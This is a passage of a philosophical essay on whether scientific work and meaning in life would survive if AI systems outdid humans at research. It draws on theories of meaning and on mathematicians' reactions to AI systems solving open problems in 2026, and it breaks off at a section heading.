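# Why People Might Still Do Science, and Find Life Meaningful, When Machines Do It Better

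## What the question supposes, and what a meaningful life is

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that outperforms the best humans at practically every intellectual task, including research. Much of the writing about it concerns whether anyone could control such a system, and the dangers if nobody could. A smaller body of work, mostly by philosophers, considers what would happen if the machines were safe. If they also did research and production better than any person, much of the work that people now build their lives around would no longer be necessary. Science is a good test case because philosophers often use it as an example of what makes a life meaningful. Thaddeus Metz, in *The good, the true, and the beautiful*, gives Darwin and Einstein as examples alongside Mandela and Picasso. Nyholm and Rüther (2023), in *Meaning in Life in AI Ethics*, list advancing knowledge through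 science among the standard cases, along with raising children wisely and making works of art.

The question assumes that machines exceed people at research and production, that they are safe, and that everyone shares in the results. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes nearly the same assumptions in *Deep Utopia* (2024). His earlier book *Superintelligence* (2014) dealt with how AI might go badly, but here he supposes that people develop the technology safely and use it well. Readers may doubt every part of this, but assuming a good outcome lets us isolate the problems that would come from success itself. If machines turned on people, or their owners kept the proceeds, people would have obvious grievances that they could state without a theory of the meaningful life.

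That trouble alone is not a reason to wish for a world without the machines, either. In *The path to utopia*, a 2024 Clearer Thinking podcast interview, Bostrom said that getting rid of the miseries of the present world would possibly be reason enough to want such a future. What people would live for in that future remains an open question.

Imagine a biologist who studies an inherited disease found in a few hundred families. She knows which gene causes it, and she has spent nine years trying to find out why the faulty gene kills one kind of nerve cell but not the cells beside it. A machine could answer that question overnight. How much this matters to her work depends on how many such machines there are and what else they are needed for.

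### Three degrees of redundancy

In the mildest case the machines only help the scientist, reading the literature and analysing her images while she still does something they cannot do. Her *marginal contribution*, meaning the difference between the outcome with her work and the outcome without it, may even grow, since she now finishes in three years what would have taken her ten. Nyholm and Rüther call AI in this role a "meaning-booster", provided it takes over the activities that people find meaningless and leaves them the meaningful ones. That is a demanding condition for a scientist, because a machine can save her time by having her ideas for her as well as by filling in her grant forms.

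Now suppose the machines do everything better than she does, but there are too few of them. Biology has 20,000 questions worth answering, the machines can answer 1,000 a year, and hers is number 12,000 in the queue, so they will reach it in twelve years. If she can answer it in five, the families get their answer seven years early, and every question behind hers moves up a place. Economists call this comparative advantage. It can make sense to give a job to the worse worker when the better worker's time is more valuable elsewhere. Human work still adds a little under this kind of scarcity, but its contribution is fragile. If the machines' capacity grows tenfold, they will reach her question in a little over a year, and her five years of work will not speed anything up.

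Bostrom calls the extreme case of automation the *post-instrumental* condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. He accepts that people always want more, but doesn't think this guarantees work for humans. Two billionaires can each want the longest yacht in the world, he told his interviewer, and no amount of growth will satisfy both, but neither has to hire people to build it if machines can do the job "better and cheaper and more efficiently". Under scarcity, a person is sometimes cheaper than a machine, even though the machine is better. In the post-instrumental condition this is almost never true, so Bostrom expects something close to full unemployment, with some exceptions.

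The post-instrumental condition also goes beyond the loss of jobs. In a review of *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) writes that Bostrom calls the end of paid work "shallow redundancy" and regards it as the easier problem, since a person without a job can still exercise to get fit and study to learn. "Deep redundancy" removes those reasons too. In Bostrom's more speculative passages, tiny robots keep the body fit during sleep and machines put new knowledge directly into the brain. The blogger Scott Alexander describes the equivalent for science in his *Book Review* of the same book on Astral Codex Ten. Either all the worthwhile discoveries have been made or the remaining ones require a particle accelerator the size of the Milky Way, though people can still contemplate the results.

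Nobody knows how far off this is; The Independent, in an article on Bostrom's ideas, put it at anywhere from years to millennia. Different fields may reach this point at different times. Mathematicians experienced some of it in 2026, when machines solved many of their open problems. The biologist, too, can feel the difficulty without brain editing, as long as the machine can answer her question and is available to do so.

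### What "meaningful" means here

Metz also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007, revised June 2026), the best overview of the subject. He begins by distinguishing the meaning *of* life, which would be the point of the human species or of the universe, from meaning *in* life, which a single person's life can have. Nearly all recent work in the English-speaking analytic tradition concerns meaning in life, and so does the question about science. According to Metz, philosophers generally agree that meaning in life is good for its own sake, comes in degrees, and differs from happiness and moral rightness.

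The standard way to distinguish meaning from happiness is the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives a person whatever experiences she likes while she believes they are real. The biologist could plug in and experience curing the disease she studies and winning a Nobel Prize. She would be happy, but she would have cured no one, and very few people think her life would be meaningful. Meaning also differs from morality. Metz points out that a person can add meaning to her life by making a scientific discovery or becoming an excellent dancer, and neither has much to do with virtue.

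Purpose is harder to separate from meaning, and people often use the words interchangeably. Here a purpose is an aim that organises a person's activity over time, whether she chose it, inherited it or had it imposed on her. Someone whose aim in life is to collect the largest ball of string in the country has a purpose, but few would call the result a meaningful life. Bostrom uses a more demanding notion of purpose, as something worthwhile that takes effort over time and draws on a person's various capacities. Machines directly threaten purpose in that sense, because they would offer a shortcut to almost any outcome. Bostrom compares the practical necessities of life to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them shape. But the shortcuts threaten meaning only if meaning depends on this kind of purpose, and philosophers disagree about whether it does.

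Philosophers disagree even about the concept of meaning. Some think it covers a cluster of related ideas, including having a noteworthy impact, deserving admiration and living out a compelling story. Others think a single idea underlies it, and Metz lists making a contribution as one candidate. If meaning is contribution, then a machine that reduces the biologist's contribution to nothing takes away the meaning of her work by definition, but if meaning is a cluster, she may lose one part of it and keep others.

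### Four accounts of where meaning comes from

Metz sorts the theories by whether a spiritual realm is central to meaning. Supernaturalists think it is, while naturalists think the physical world is enough. Naturalists disagree about how much a life's meaning depends on the attitudes of the person living it.

Subjectivists think those attitudes alone determine whether a life is meaningful. Harry Frankfurt, an influential subjectivist, held that a life is meaningful exactly to the extent that the person cares about or loves something. Richard Taylor uses the example of Sisyphus, whom the gods of Greek myth condemn to roll a stone up a hill for ever, though it always rolls back down. Taylor imagines that the gods also give him a passion for rolling stones. The labour is the same, but according to Taylor, Sisyphus's life is now meaningful because it fulfils him. If that is right, a machine that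 does the biologist's work better does not make her life less meaningful, as long as she still cares about her nerve cells.

Caring seems too easy a test for a meaningful life. Critics ask about a man who devotes himself to keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on his head, and a subjectivist must either call his life meaningful or explain what is wrong with his kind of caring. Metz attributes one repair to Cheshire Calhoun, which requires the person to judge that she has good reason to value the thing for its own sake. This excludes some of the odd cases, but it also means that a machine could threaten the meaning the biologist finds in her work. She may well have judged that work valuable because people needed it, and the machine gives her grounds to reconsider.

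Objectivists hold that some things are worth doing whether or not anyone cares about them. *The Good Cause Account of the Meaning of Life* (Smuts, 2013) defends a pure version of this view, in which a life is meaningful to the extent that it causes good, even if the person neither intends the good nor knows about it. Smuts's example is George Bailey, the small-town banker in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who thinks his life has come to nothing until an angel shows him how much worse off the town would have been without him. Smuts holds that George's life was meaningful all along, and would have been even if he had died in despair.

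Smuts adds that it makes no difference whether the same good would have come about without the person. In his example, if Hitler had never lived, someone else would have carried out the same crimes just as effectively, and the only difference Hitler made was to give a hungry child a hot meal. If meaning lay in the difference a person makes, Hitler's life would be meaningful. Since that is absurd, Smuts concludes that what counts is the good or evil a person actually causes. On that reasoning, if the biologist finds the mechanism of her disease, the finding is hers, even though a machine would have made it the next night.

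The Hitler case refutes the view that a life should be measured only by the difference the person makes, but it is less useful to someone deciding what to do. George Bailey is looking back on loans he has already made. The biologist is choosing how to spend the next five years when she could get the answer by asking a machine, and it isn't absurd for her to think that the families care when the treatment comes and hardly at all who causes it. Another philosopher, Alexander Dietz, keeps the comparison that Smuts discards. On his definition, a contribution must leave the world better than it would otherwise have been. Smuts's account also offers nothing to a person who simply asks the machine. He discusses Nozick's "results machine", which produces any result its user could have produced, and replies that pressing a button is rarely difficult enough to be an achievement and may not even count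 as causing the result.

Susan Wolf combines the two views. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, Wolf (2007) argues that meaning arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". The person has to love something worthy of love and engage with it actively. Wolf gives the example of an article she agonises over because she wants the argument to be sound, well past the point where more effort does her any good. On this view, a life spent on excellent work would lack meaning if the work bored the person, and so would a life spent on worthless work, however much she enjoyed it. Wolf's example of the second is someone who loves doing crossword puzzles all day and has the leisure to do nothing else.

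The crossword example should worry the biologist, because once a machine can answer her question on request, her research starts to look a little like solving a puzzle whose answer somebody already has. But nobody invented the nerve cells as a puzzle, and how they die is worth knowing in a way that a crossword answer is not. Much also depends on what active engagement requires. Wolf says a person can engage with a valuable thing by creating, protecting, promoting or honouring it. Machines could make a person's efforts at the first three superfluous, but she would be as free as before to honour it herself, even if a machine honoured it too.

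Wolf and Smuts disagree sharply over the subjective half. Wolf imagines that Sisyphus's stone, unknown to him, scares off vultures that would otherwise have destroyed a village, and she thinks his life is still plainly meaningless. Smuts accepts that his own theory makes it at least somewhat meaningful, and sees no problem, because a life can have meaning and still not be worth living. But he is using "meaning" in a weak sense, and a biologist wondering whether to continue her research would hardly be content with a meaning she could have without noticing.

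Supernaturalists tie meaning to God or to an immortal soul. In the oldest version, a life has meaning to the extent that it fulfils the purpose God has assigned it. If the biologist believes that God has called her to serve the sick, the machine's speed does not settle whether she has answered the call, although she may have to rethink how to serve them now. Critics reply that some lives, such as Einstein's, seem meaningful even if there is no God. Largely for this reason, most supernaturalists now defend the moderate position that a life without God or a soul can have some meaning but not the greatest kind. Metz also discusses nihilists, who think that no human life has meaning, in which case superintelligence cannot take any away.

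### Motives and reasons

A motive is what moves a person to do something, while a reason, in the sense used here, is what would justify doing it. Philosophers have often supposed that people act either for their own benefit or from duty, and Wolf devotes a large part of her lectures to arguing that this leaves out much of what people live by. When she sits up all night sewing her daughter's butterfly costume, neither self-interest nor morality requires it. She acts from what she calls a reason of love. She extends the phrase to philosophy, the cello and a garden, and a good deal of science seems to be done for such reasons too.

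Love can explain an action without justifying it, and Wolf describes two ways this can happen. A person may be wrong about what is good for the thing she loves, as when a gardener overwaters her plants. Or a person may love something more than it deserves, as when a teenager signs over his trust fund to a cult. So scientists' reports of why they do their work are good evidence of their motives, but they don't show that those motives are good reasons, or that they would still be good reasons if nobody needed the work.

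If the machine answered the biologist's question on Tuesday and nobody told her, she would still go to work on Wednesday for the sake of the families. Her motive would be unchanged, but the reason behind it would be gone, because the families would no longer need what she is going to find. If she then heard the news and carried on because she wanted to see for herself why those cells die, she would have a motive that the machine's answer doesn't remove. Whether that motive also justifies five more years at the bench is a separate question, and she can't settle it by how much she wants to go on.

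## What mathematicians said when machines solved their open problems

In 2026 mathematicians were in something like the biologist's position. Between May and November, AI systems answered hundreds of questions that people had been working on, some for decades, and many of those people then wrote or talked about what it was like. No other field of research seems to have gone through this yet, so their accounts are the best evidence available about which motives survive when a machine finds the answer first, although these machines were not superintelligent and mathematics is an unusual science.

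### The results, May to November

Specialists took serious notice in May, when an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The conjecture set a limit on how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Washington Post reported that Noga Alon of Princeton called the result a "spectacular solution". A week later human researchers built on the model's work, using its technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026).

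On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results, from an internal version of its next model, Astra. The company said that nobody had made progress on the main question in any of them for at least a decade, and that each had cost less than $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out on his blog that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on and failed to solve. OpenAI published files for the proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. Experts quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* objected to the company's conduct. Tasmin Chu (2026), in *Mathematicians need to act*, complained that one of the ten proofs relied heavily on work by Andreas Thom and Gabor Kun, and that press accounts tend to play down such reliance.

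In early September, a dispute arose over work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They are the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released papers showing that some of the equations for fluids pushed by a smooth external force can break down after a finite time. On the same day, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a forced version of the Navier–Stokes problem. Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* that Buckmaster alleged an OpenAI researcher had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author, which the researcher denied. According to The Indian Express, a later preprint argued that OpenAI's Lean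 proof did not match the argument in its paper.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it has not released or named. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The average result took about three hours of computing on the scale of ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts fall into 372 families, and the best-known claims include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, from theoretical computer science, and of a weak version of the Riemann hypothesis. Roberts notes in *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* that none of the manuscripts solved a Millennium problem.

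The quality was uneven. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that one. OpenAI says it has Lean proofs for 300 of the remaining 719 results. Respekt's *OpenAI právě podnikla kobercový nálet na matematiku* classed roughly a third of the results as proofs of widely known conjectures, a third as important within a single field, and the rest as minor or as variants. Researchers also found nonsensical explanations and results that people had already proved, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. So in the first days, people were often grieving over proofs that nobody had checked yet.

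On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note saying that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, together with a generalised version covering a wider family of functions. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it implies that prime numbers are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be. Alpöge supplied the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, with no readable version. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the original hypothesis in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had checked that the file states the real hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves that statement and no other, and that several independent programs accept the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks that also covered the generalised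 version, and found no errors. By 26 November he had also passed a version of about 76,000 lines that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had rewritten with Claude.

Hardly anyone understands the proof yet. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, a 265-page working draft, reduces the argument to thirteen hypotheses that still have no written proof. Some early reports said that a full text would run to 250,000 pages, but Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explained that Alpöge later called that figure a joke. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to pay him. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Japanese edition of HeadTopics reported that the institute moved the hypothesis from its unsolved problems to its "active" ones in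 early December.

Some mathematicians had expected this, though not so soon. In September Richard Schwartz of Brown University published a short story in which AI proves the Riemann hypothesis in 2035. According to Revue21's *Maths et IA* (2026), the main character works in a shrunken department whose only job is to decipher the machines' papers, and he prints out the announcement and goes home.

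### Optimism in July

Late in July, before most of this had happened, a reporter for Timothy B. Lee's newsletter Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians at the profession's main congress, in Philadelphia. They ranged from new graduate students to winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The resulting article, *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, says the reporter was surprised that many were optimistic, at least about their own work in the near future.

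Most of the mathematicians used AI to search the literature. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis, used to face a 500-page textbook whenever he needed a tool from another area, without knowing whether it would help. Now AI points him to the pages he needs, and he is more motivated to read them. He also has it fill gaps in proofs, but only after he has a picture of the whole project, because he wants it to speed up his ideas, not replace them. Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal, expected people to keep supplying new theories and AI the technical details, with people redefining what counted as a detail as AI improved. He added that "the joy we get from studying math will not change."

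Deng made two predictions there, and only the second concerns motives. Neckrasov and most of the others were describing the mildest degree of redundancy, in which the machine helps and the person still adds something. Their good spirits show that mathematicians can enjoy having a strong assistant, but are weak evidence of what would happen if the assistant no longer needed them. Deng did not say whether the joy would last if his first prediction proved wrong. Jacob Tsimerman, another of that week's medallists, who was about to leave for a job in AI safety, thought it was wrong. He told the reporter that people had said a machine that could talk would never do mathematics, and then that a machine that could win school competitions would never do research.

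### What people said they had lost

After the October release, well over a hundred mathematicians wrote testimonies for a blog called Proofs and Prompts. Steven Boykey Sidley, a columnist who quotes from them in Daily Maverick, compares the collection to a book of condolence. People who felt nothing in particular had little reason to write, so the testimonies can't show how common the distress was, but they are more useful for learning what it was about.

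The most widely quoted reaction came from Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022 for work on phase transitions. On the night of the release he cried so hard that he woke his daughter. He had expected a few of his favourite problems to fall eventually, but the model had solved every major open problem he had ever mentioned in a lecture, a paper or a grant proposal. Jagran Josh's *'Annihilated My Research Area'* reports that the released papers covered 16 of his questions. In one of the social media replies it collects, a reader argued that Duminil-Copin was obviously not going to lose his job, so his grief must have come from losing the things that motivated him. Another objected that nobody can annihilate a field of research by finding solutions.

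He reacted within hours of the shock, but shock was only part of the reason. In an essay published in September, just before the Navier–Stokes announcement, he had already written that AI proofs were destroying the landscape of mathematics and making it harder to live in after each explosion. Whether a solution can annihilate a field depends on what its members wanted from the field, and the mathematicians who wrote that autumn had wanted rather different things.

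Some mathematicians wanted to be first. Steven Strogatz of Cornell, who writes popular books about mathematics and had broken down in several interviews, said on a New York Times podcast that people were losing the chance to be the hero who cracks a problem, understands it and explains it to the world. Tsimerman had described a similar motive when he won his medal. He told Quanta Magazine (2026) that truth and beauty are there from a distance, but "when you're zoomed in, you just want to win." Timothy Gowers of Cambridge twice spent considerable time on a problem that an AI model then solved at its first attempt. He was glad to have the solutions but said it felt like having the rug pulled out from under him, so he seems to have wanted more than the answers.

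For others the loss was time. Chu, who works on percolation theory and is early in her career, grieved for the years of quiet thinking she had expected to spend on her favourite problem, rather than for its answer. Matt Zaremsky's group had worked for four years on the Boone–Higman conjecture and made about one breakthrough a year. He compared what happened next to a trillion-dollar company dynamiting a site where archaeologists were slowly uncovering a magnificent dinosaur, then handing them the bones and driving off. Alain Valette of the University of Neuchâtel wrote that he was standing among ruins, because the questions that had guided 46 years of his career were gone.

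Chu can still leave the manuscript unread and think about her problem for as long as she likes, so her complaint must be about more than losing the chance to think. Perhaps she wanted to think about something that nobody knew. Terence Tao, probably the most famous living mathematician, remarked that one cannot unhear a spoiler, and he was horrified at the waste of patient work by graduate students and postdocs. Unlike a film spoiler, which affects only the people who hear it, a solution means the problem is no longer open even for someone who avoids reading it.

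Some of the distress was about careers. Chu had to rewrite a grant proposal due the following week, and Tristan Humbert, who was applying for postdoctoral jobs, spent the morning redrafting a research plan that had become obsolete. Buckmaster said the release had wiped out the whole research programmes of many people early in their careers. These worries make the testimonies harder to use as evidence about motives, since a person whose livelihood is in danger may describe the danger in nobler terms. If everyone shared in the machines' output, this part of the loss would shrink, though perhaps not disappear, because a research post also gives people years of quiet thinking. Valette and Duminil-Copin are better witnesses on this point because neither was looking for a job.

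Several people spoke of something like beauty. Sam Hughes asked only, "How much beauty have we lost?" Kirwin Hampshire wrote about it at the greatest length in *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, an essay from late July, when AI systems had produced only a handful of counterexamples. He calls himself an embryonic mathematician and the essay a record of a spiritual crisis. He argues against a consolation he had heard from colleagues, that even if AI proves theorems better than people, mathematicians can still judge, teach and enjoy the results and write proofs for fun. He replies first that nobody will pay them to do it. His second reply, which he thinks matters more, is that discovering new mathematics has been one of the ways in which people "encountered the divine and mystical".

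The consolation might still work if learning old mathematics gave the same experience, and Hampshire admits that it sometimes does. But he thinks this is because the learner is retracing another person's path, so that even a student alone with a textbook is in conversation with somebody. On that view, a student learning a theorem that no person discovered is in conversation with nobody. He then imagines a demon that completes an author's every story in a million versions as soon as she starts to write it. He thinks she would probably go on writing, and asks why anyone would put her through it. He therefore accepts that the motive to create would probably survive, but worries that acting on it would be a torment. One reader, who described himself as a lost senior, replied that computers had not killed chess and that there would be a place for Hampshire, but admitted that the seniors' seats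 were "much more comfortable".

Zaremsky's dig was also a group effort, and this shared side of research was under strain before October. Chu wrote in August that she was working on a result with a clear proof strategy. A colleague she told about it would need three to six months and about 70 pages to write it up, and other mathematicians would consider doing so in poor taste. An AI model could write it up for perhaps $200. She concluded that mathematicians now had reason to keep their ideas to themselves. After the October release, Buckmaster said, some researchers feared that they had helped to produce the results by using AI tools, and were less likely to discuss their work in public.

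Much of the anger was about how OpenAI had behaved. The Association for Human Mathematics called for a boycott and said that nobody had asked for the work. OpenAI had consulted an advisory group of mathematicians, but it did not follow their recommendations to name the model and publish the prompts. Sidley thinks how OpenAI acted made little difference, since some other company would soon have done the same. He is probably right about the mathematics, but less clearly right about how mathematicians felt. Zaremsky's dinosaur story is partly about who set off the dynamite, and the testimonies might have been different if the machines had arrived more gently or slowly.

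### Goals that used to advance together

In a public lecture at the July congress, Tao had offered a way to make sense of these differences. He listed reasons why mathematicians do research and said he did not think anyone had compiled a complete list. For a long time nobody needed one, because the goals were "aligned". A mathematician who solved a hard problem also came to understand the subject better and joined a community of people working on it. Chu's list from August includes beauty, competition, a stable livelihood, prestige, the joy of solving problems and the desire to understand. Until recently one good theorem could serve all of these goals, so a mathematician never had to find out which she cared about most.

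Machines separate the goals because they are so much better at some than at others. In July Tao gave the example of a major result that somebody proves and verifies but that no human can understand or explain, and he thought mathematicians were very close to seeing one. The Riemann proof fits that description for now. Tao had also argued, in an online discussion in November 2025, that people gain more than a proof by searching for one. They try strategies, compare them with earlier work and learn from failed attempts, he said, and most of this benefits only the researchers themselves, through their skill and experience (Tao, 2025). By October he was blunter, telling an audience at Caltech that "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" was now harming mathematics.

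In September, 25 Fields medallists, including Duminil-Copin, wrote in an open letter that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that mass production of true and false statements could destroy fertile ground, as Mint reported in *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*. Collas (2026) goes further in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*. He argues that theorems and proofs were always by-products of mathematical work, whose real product is human understanding, so the anxiety of the past year is legitimate but about the wrong loss.

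Collas may be right about what mathematics is for, but he seems to be wrong about what motivates mathematicians, at least Tsimerman and Chu. Tsimerman wants to win, and Chu wants her years of thinking, although she also calls understanding the primary goal of mathematics. She quotes Tsimerman's remark that many people enjoy mathematics mainly for the problem solving and might not want to continue without it. Members of a profession can agree on its purpose but be motivated by other things, and the profession would have trouble if those motives disappeared. In a Nautilus essay (2026), a mathematician of 45 years' standing who believes that the profession spent the past century giving more prestige to proofs than to understanding welcomes AI as a chance to correct this.

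The most prominent attempt to write down what mathematicians want to keep is the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics. A working group released it in June 2026, after a conference in September 2025. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 3,000 mathematicians have signed. The declaration lists values characteristic of mathematical research, the threats to each, and recommendations for individuals, institutions, policymakers and AI companies. It asks that researchers be open about their use of AI tools, that authors keep their rights, and that people remain responsible for mathematical results. Gowers broadly supports it but has not signed, and his main worry is a literature that no living community understands. Chu finds its statements unobjectionable but too weak. Hampshire calls it "a well-muffled scream", understandably, since all three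 requests concern honest conduct and none would give him back the experience of discovery.

### Those who were glad

Some mathematicians were simply pleased. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London did weeks of routine work in a day and felt that he was becoming the conductor instead of the whole orchestra. Strogatz, after the tears, was comforted by a colleague who compared the new models to a new telescope, because people still have to decide where to point it. Both men assumed, like the optimists in Philadelphia, that they would still have something to direct. James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields medallist, was "super excited" by the proof of the Riemann hypothesis but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI. Both reactions make sense if he wanted to know why the hypothesis is true as well as whether it is.

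People's actions in the days after that proof may be better evidence than their words. Dozens compiled Alpöge's code within a day, and Rubinstein had finished a 164-page first draft of his guide by the day after the announcement. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge admitted in his note that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. He said he meant to understand the argument and write it up properly. He works for the company whose product he was praising, and it floated on the stock market that week, but that gives him no obvious reason to promise himself years of study. People evidently still wanted to understand the proof after a machine had found it. It is harder to say whether they wanted to understand it for its own sake, because nobody had yet explained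 it, and the first person to do so would still be a hero of the kind Strogatz had in mind.

All of this comes from mathematics, and Chu gives a reason to think that mathematicians are a special case. She borrows an example from her friend Marcel Goh, a doctoral student at McGill University, of a doctor who could see twice as many patients, and diagnose them more accurately, with an AI tool. Both think it would be wrong for the doctor to refuse the tool. Chu argues that most pure mathematicians face no such demand and may go more slowly, because their results rarely affect anyone except other mathematicians. The biologist's position is much closer to the doctor's. It would be wrong for her to wish that somebody had held back the answer about the nerve cells for five years so that she could look for it herself. She might feel a relief that Chu and Zaremsky had no reason to feel, since the families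 would have what she had been trying to give them. Or she might discover that helping them had been her main reason for going to the laboratory, and so lose more than the mathematicians did.

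## Making a difference to what gets discovered

If the biologist goes to the laboratory mainly to help the families, she has nothing left to give them once a machine makes the discovery first. Dietz (2023) turns this worry into an argument about people in general in *Too Easy, Too Good, Too Late?*. He notes that philosophers had touched on parts of it but had never addressed it directly.

### Three ways to lose the chance

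Dietz starts from Gwen Bradford's definition of an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product, outcome or goal. The product need not be worth anything. Bradford argues that standing on top of Everest has no value, but climbing it is an achievement, and so is a daring robbery. A *contribution* is an achievement that also makes the world better than it would otherwise have been. Dietz's name for the view that people should expect to run out of chances to do this is *contribution pessimism*. The case for it has three steps:

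1. Making contributions is an important part of a good life.
2. An achievement is a contribution only if it makes the world better than it would have been without it.
3. People may well lose the chance to make that difference, because something else does the work, because little remains to improve, or because the project comes to an end.

To show that contributions matter, Dietz imagines several lives for the same scientist. In one, years of dedicated work lead to a cure for a rare disease. In the others, she spends her days watching television, looks for the cure and fails, or works on questions of no scientific interest. The life with the cure seems the best one for her, apart from what it does for the patients. Dietz is assuming that some things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them, which a reader who thinks only pleasure counts can reject. He adds that such a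 reader might still think contributions make a life more meaningful, and he cites Smuts and Wolf in support. Smuts's view fits awkwardly with Dietz's, though, since it doesn't matter to Smuts whether the good would have come about anyway.

Dietz tells a story for each of the three ways to lose the chance. The one closest to superintelligence is *replacement*. The gods tell Sisyphus that the next time his boulder reaches the top of the hill it will stay there, and they will use it to build a marvellous temple. They have also summoned Heracles, who could easily push the boulder up by himself. Sisyphus can ignore Heracles and go on pushing, but the temple will get its stone either way. He wouldn't even save Heracles much effort, because the job takes Heracles almost none. Dietz thinks machines may put everybody in this position, and cites a 2018 survey in which experts estimated a 50% chance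 that AI would outperform people at every task within 45 years.

*Improvement* can take away the chance to make a difference even if nobody competes for the work. In one thought experiment, Sisyphus looks after Zeus's garden, where he searches every day for weeds to dig up and bare ground to plant, and never finds any. Dietz argues that as life gets better, people who want to help others may come to resemble him. Some problems disappear, as smallpox did, and further benefits cost more to provide. Economists have found that each doubling of income raises people's reported satisfaction by about the same amount, so an extra $500 a year raises it roughly 140 times as much for someone who has $500 as for someone who has $100,000. Dietz adds that a benefit may matter less, morally, when the person who receives it is already well off. In medicine this is a strange thing to fear, because if inherited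 diseases disappeared, the biologist could hardly wish them back to have something to cure.

*Completion* concerns finite projects. Alexander the Great supposedly wept because he had no more worlds to conquer, and Dietz observes that Alexander's problem was that the world was finite. Science might be finite too. Dietz says his evidence for this is more speculative than his evidence for the other two, and he claims only that the whole case is strong enough to be worth grappling with.

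### The value of a head start

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a discovery as making information arrive earlier. Its value is the value of having the information sooner, which can be much less than the value of the information itself. He repeats a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal shows that the winner was capable of doing something important and didn't do it. Katja Grace's summary of his chapter, *Superintelligence 29*, adds that someone who solves a mathematical question also frees whoever would have solved it later to do something else.

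This idea gives a way to calculate a contribution. Let H be the time at which a person would find a result, M the time at which a machine would find it, and v the value of having the result for one year. Then:

contribution = v × (M − H) if the person is sooner, and 0 if the machine is.

Suppose the biologist needs five more years, and that doctors who knew why the cells die could save four people a year.

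| When the machine would find it (M) | When she would find it (H) | Her head start | Lives her work saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 5 years | 35 years | 140 |
| 12 years | 5 years | 7 years | 28 |
| 6 years | 5 years | 1 year | 4 |
| 1 year | 5 years | none | 0 |
| 1 night | 5 years | none | 0 |

Her contribution shrinks by four lives for every year faster the machines get, and reaches zero when they are as fast as she is. After that, a machine that needs a night instead of a year saves four more lives, but her contribution is zero either way. So a machine does not have to be superintelligent to end her contribution. It only has to answer this one question as quickly as she does, which a rival laboratory could always have done.

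In mathematics there are rough figures for both times. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which collects unsolved problems to test AI on, asks contributors how long the mathematician best suited to their problem would need, working full time, to have an even chance of solving it. Their guesses range from one to four weeks for some problems to three to ten years for others. The October results took an average of about three hours of computing, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) put the Navier–Stokes result at 88 hours. These are different sets of problems, and the machine's average leaves out its failures. OpenAI has not said which of the 4,000 problems its agents failed to solve, so a mathematician whose problem is missing from the release can't tell whether it was too hard.

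That uncertainty makes human work worth more than the table suggests. If the biologist thinks it equally likely that a machine will find her answer next year and that none will for fifteen years, her work gains the families nothing in the first case and ten years in the second. The average is five years, or twenty lives. Most scientists in 2026 were probably in a similar position, though the chance that a machine would soon find their answers was rising. According to The Decoder, Gowers predicted in 2000 that computers would transform research in pure mathematics at some point in the next century. In December 2025 Tao predicted, in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, that AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures within a few years, and ten months later it resolved hundreds.

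Even if she knew M exactly, scarce computing power would leave her something to do, because M includes the time a question waits for a machine. The Navier–Stokes effort used thousands of agents in parallel, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026), and two thousand agents running for 88 hours use about 20 years of machine time. In The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, the computer scientist Vaishnavi Sundararajan questioned whether ordinary academics would have access to comparable systems. As long as there is a queue, a person can take a question from the back, as the biologist could when hers was number 12,000. But the questions at the back are there because they matter least, so the longest head starts go with the smallest values of v. Both the head starts and the values shrink as computing gets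 cheaper. In the same article, the mathematician Vamsi Pritham Pingali considered what would happen if a model as good as a Fields medallist cost $100 a month. At that price the queue might be very short.

### Whether a difference is needed
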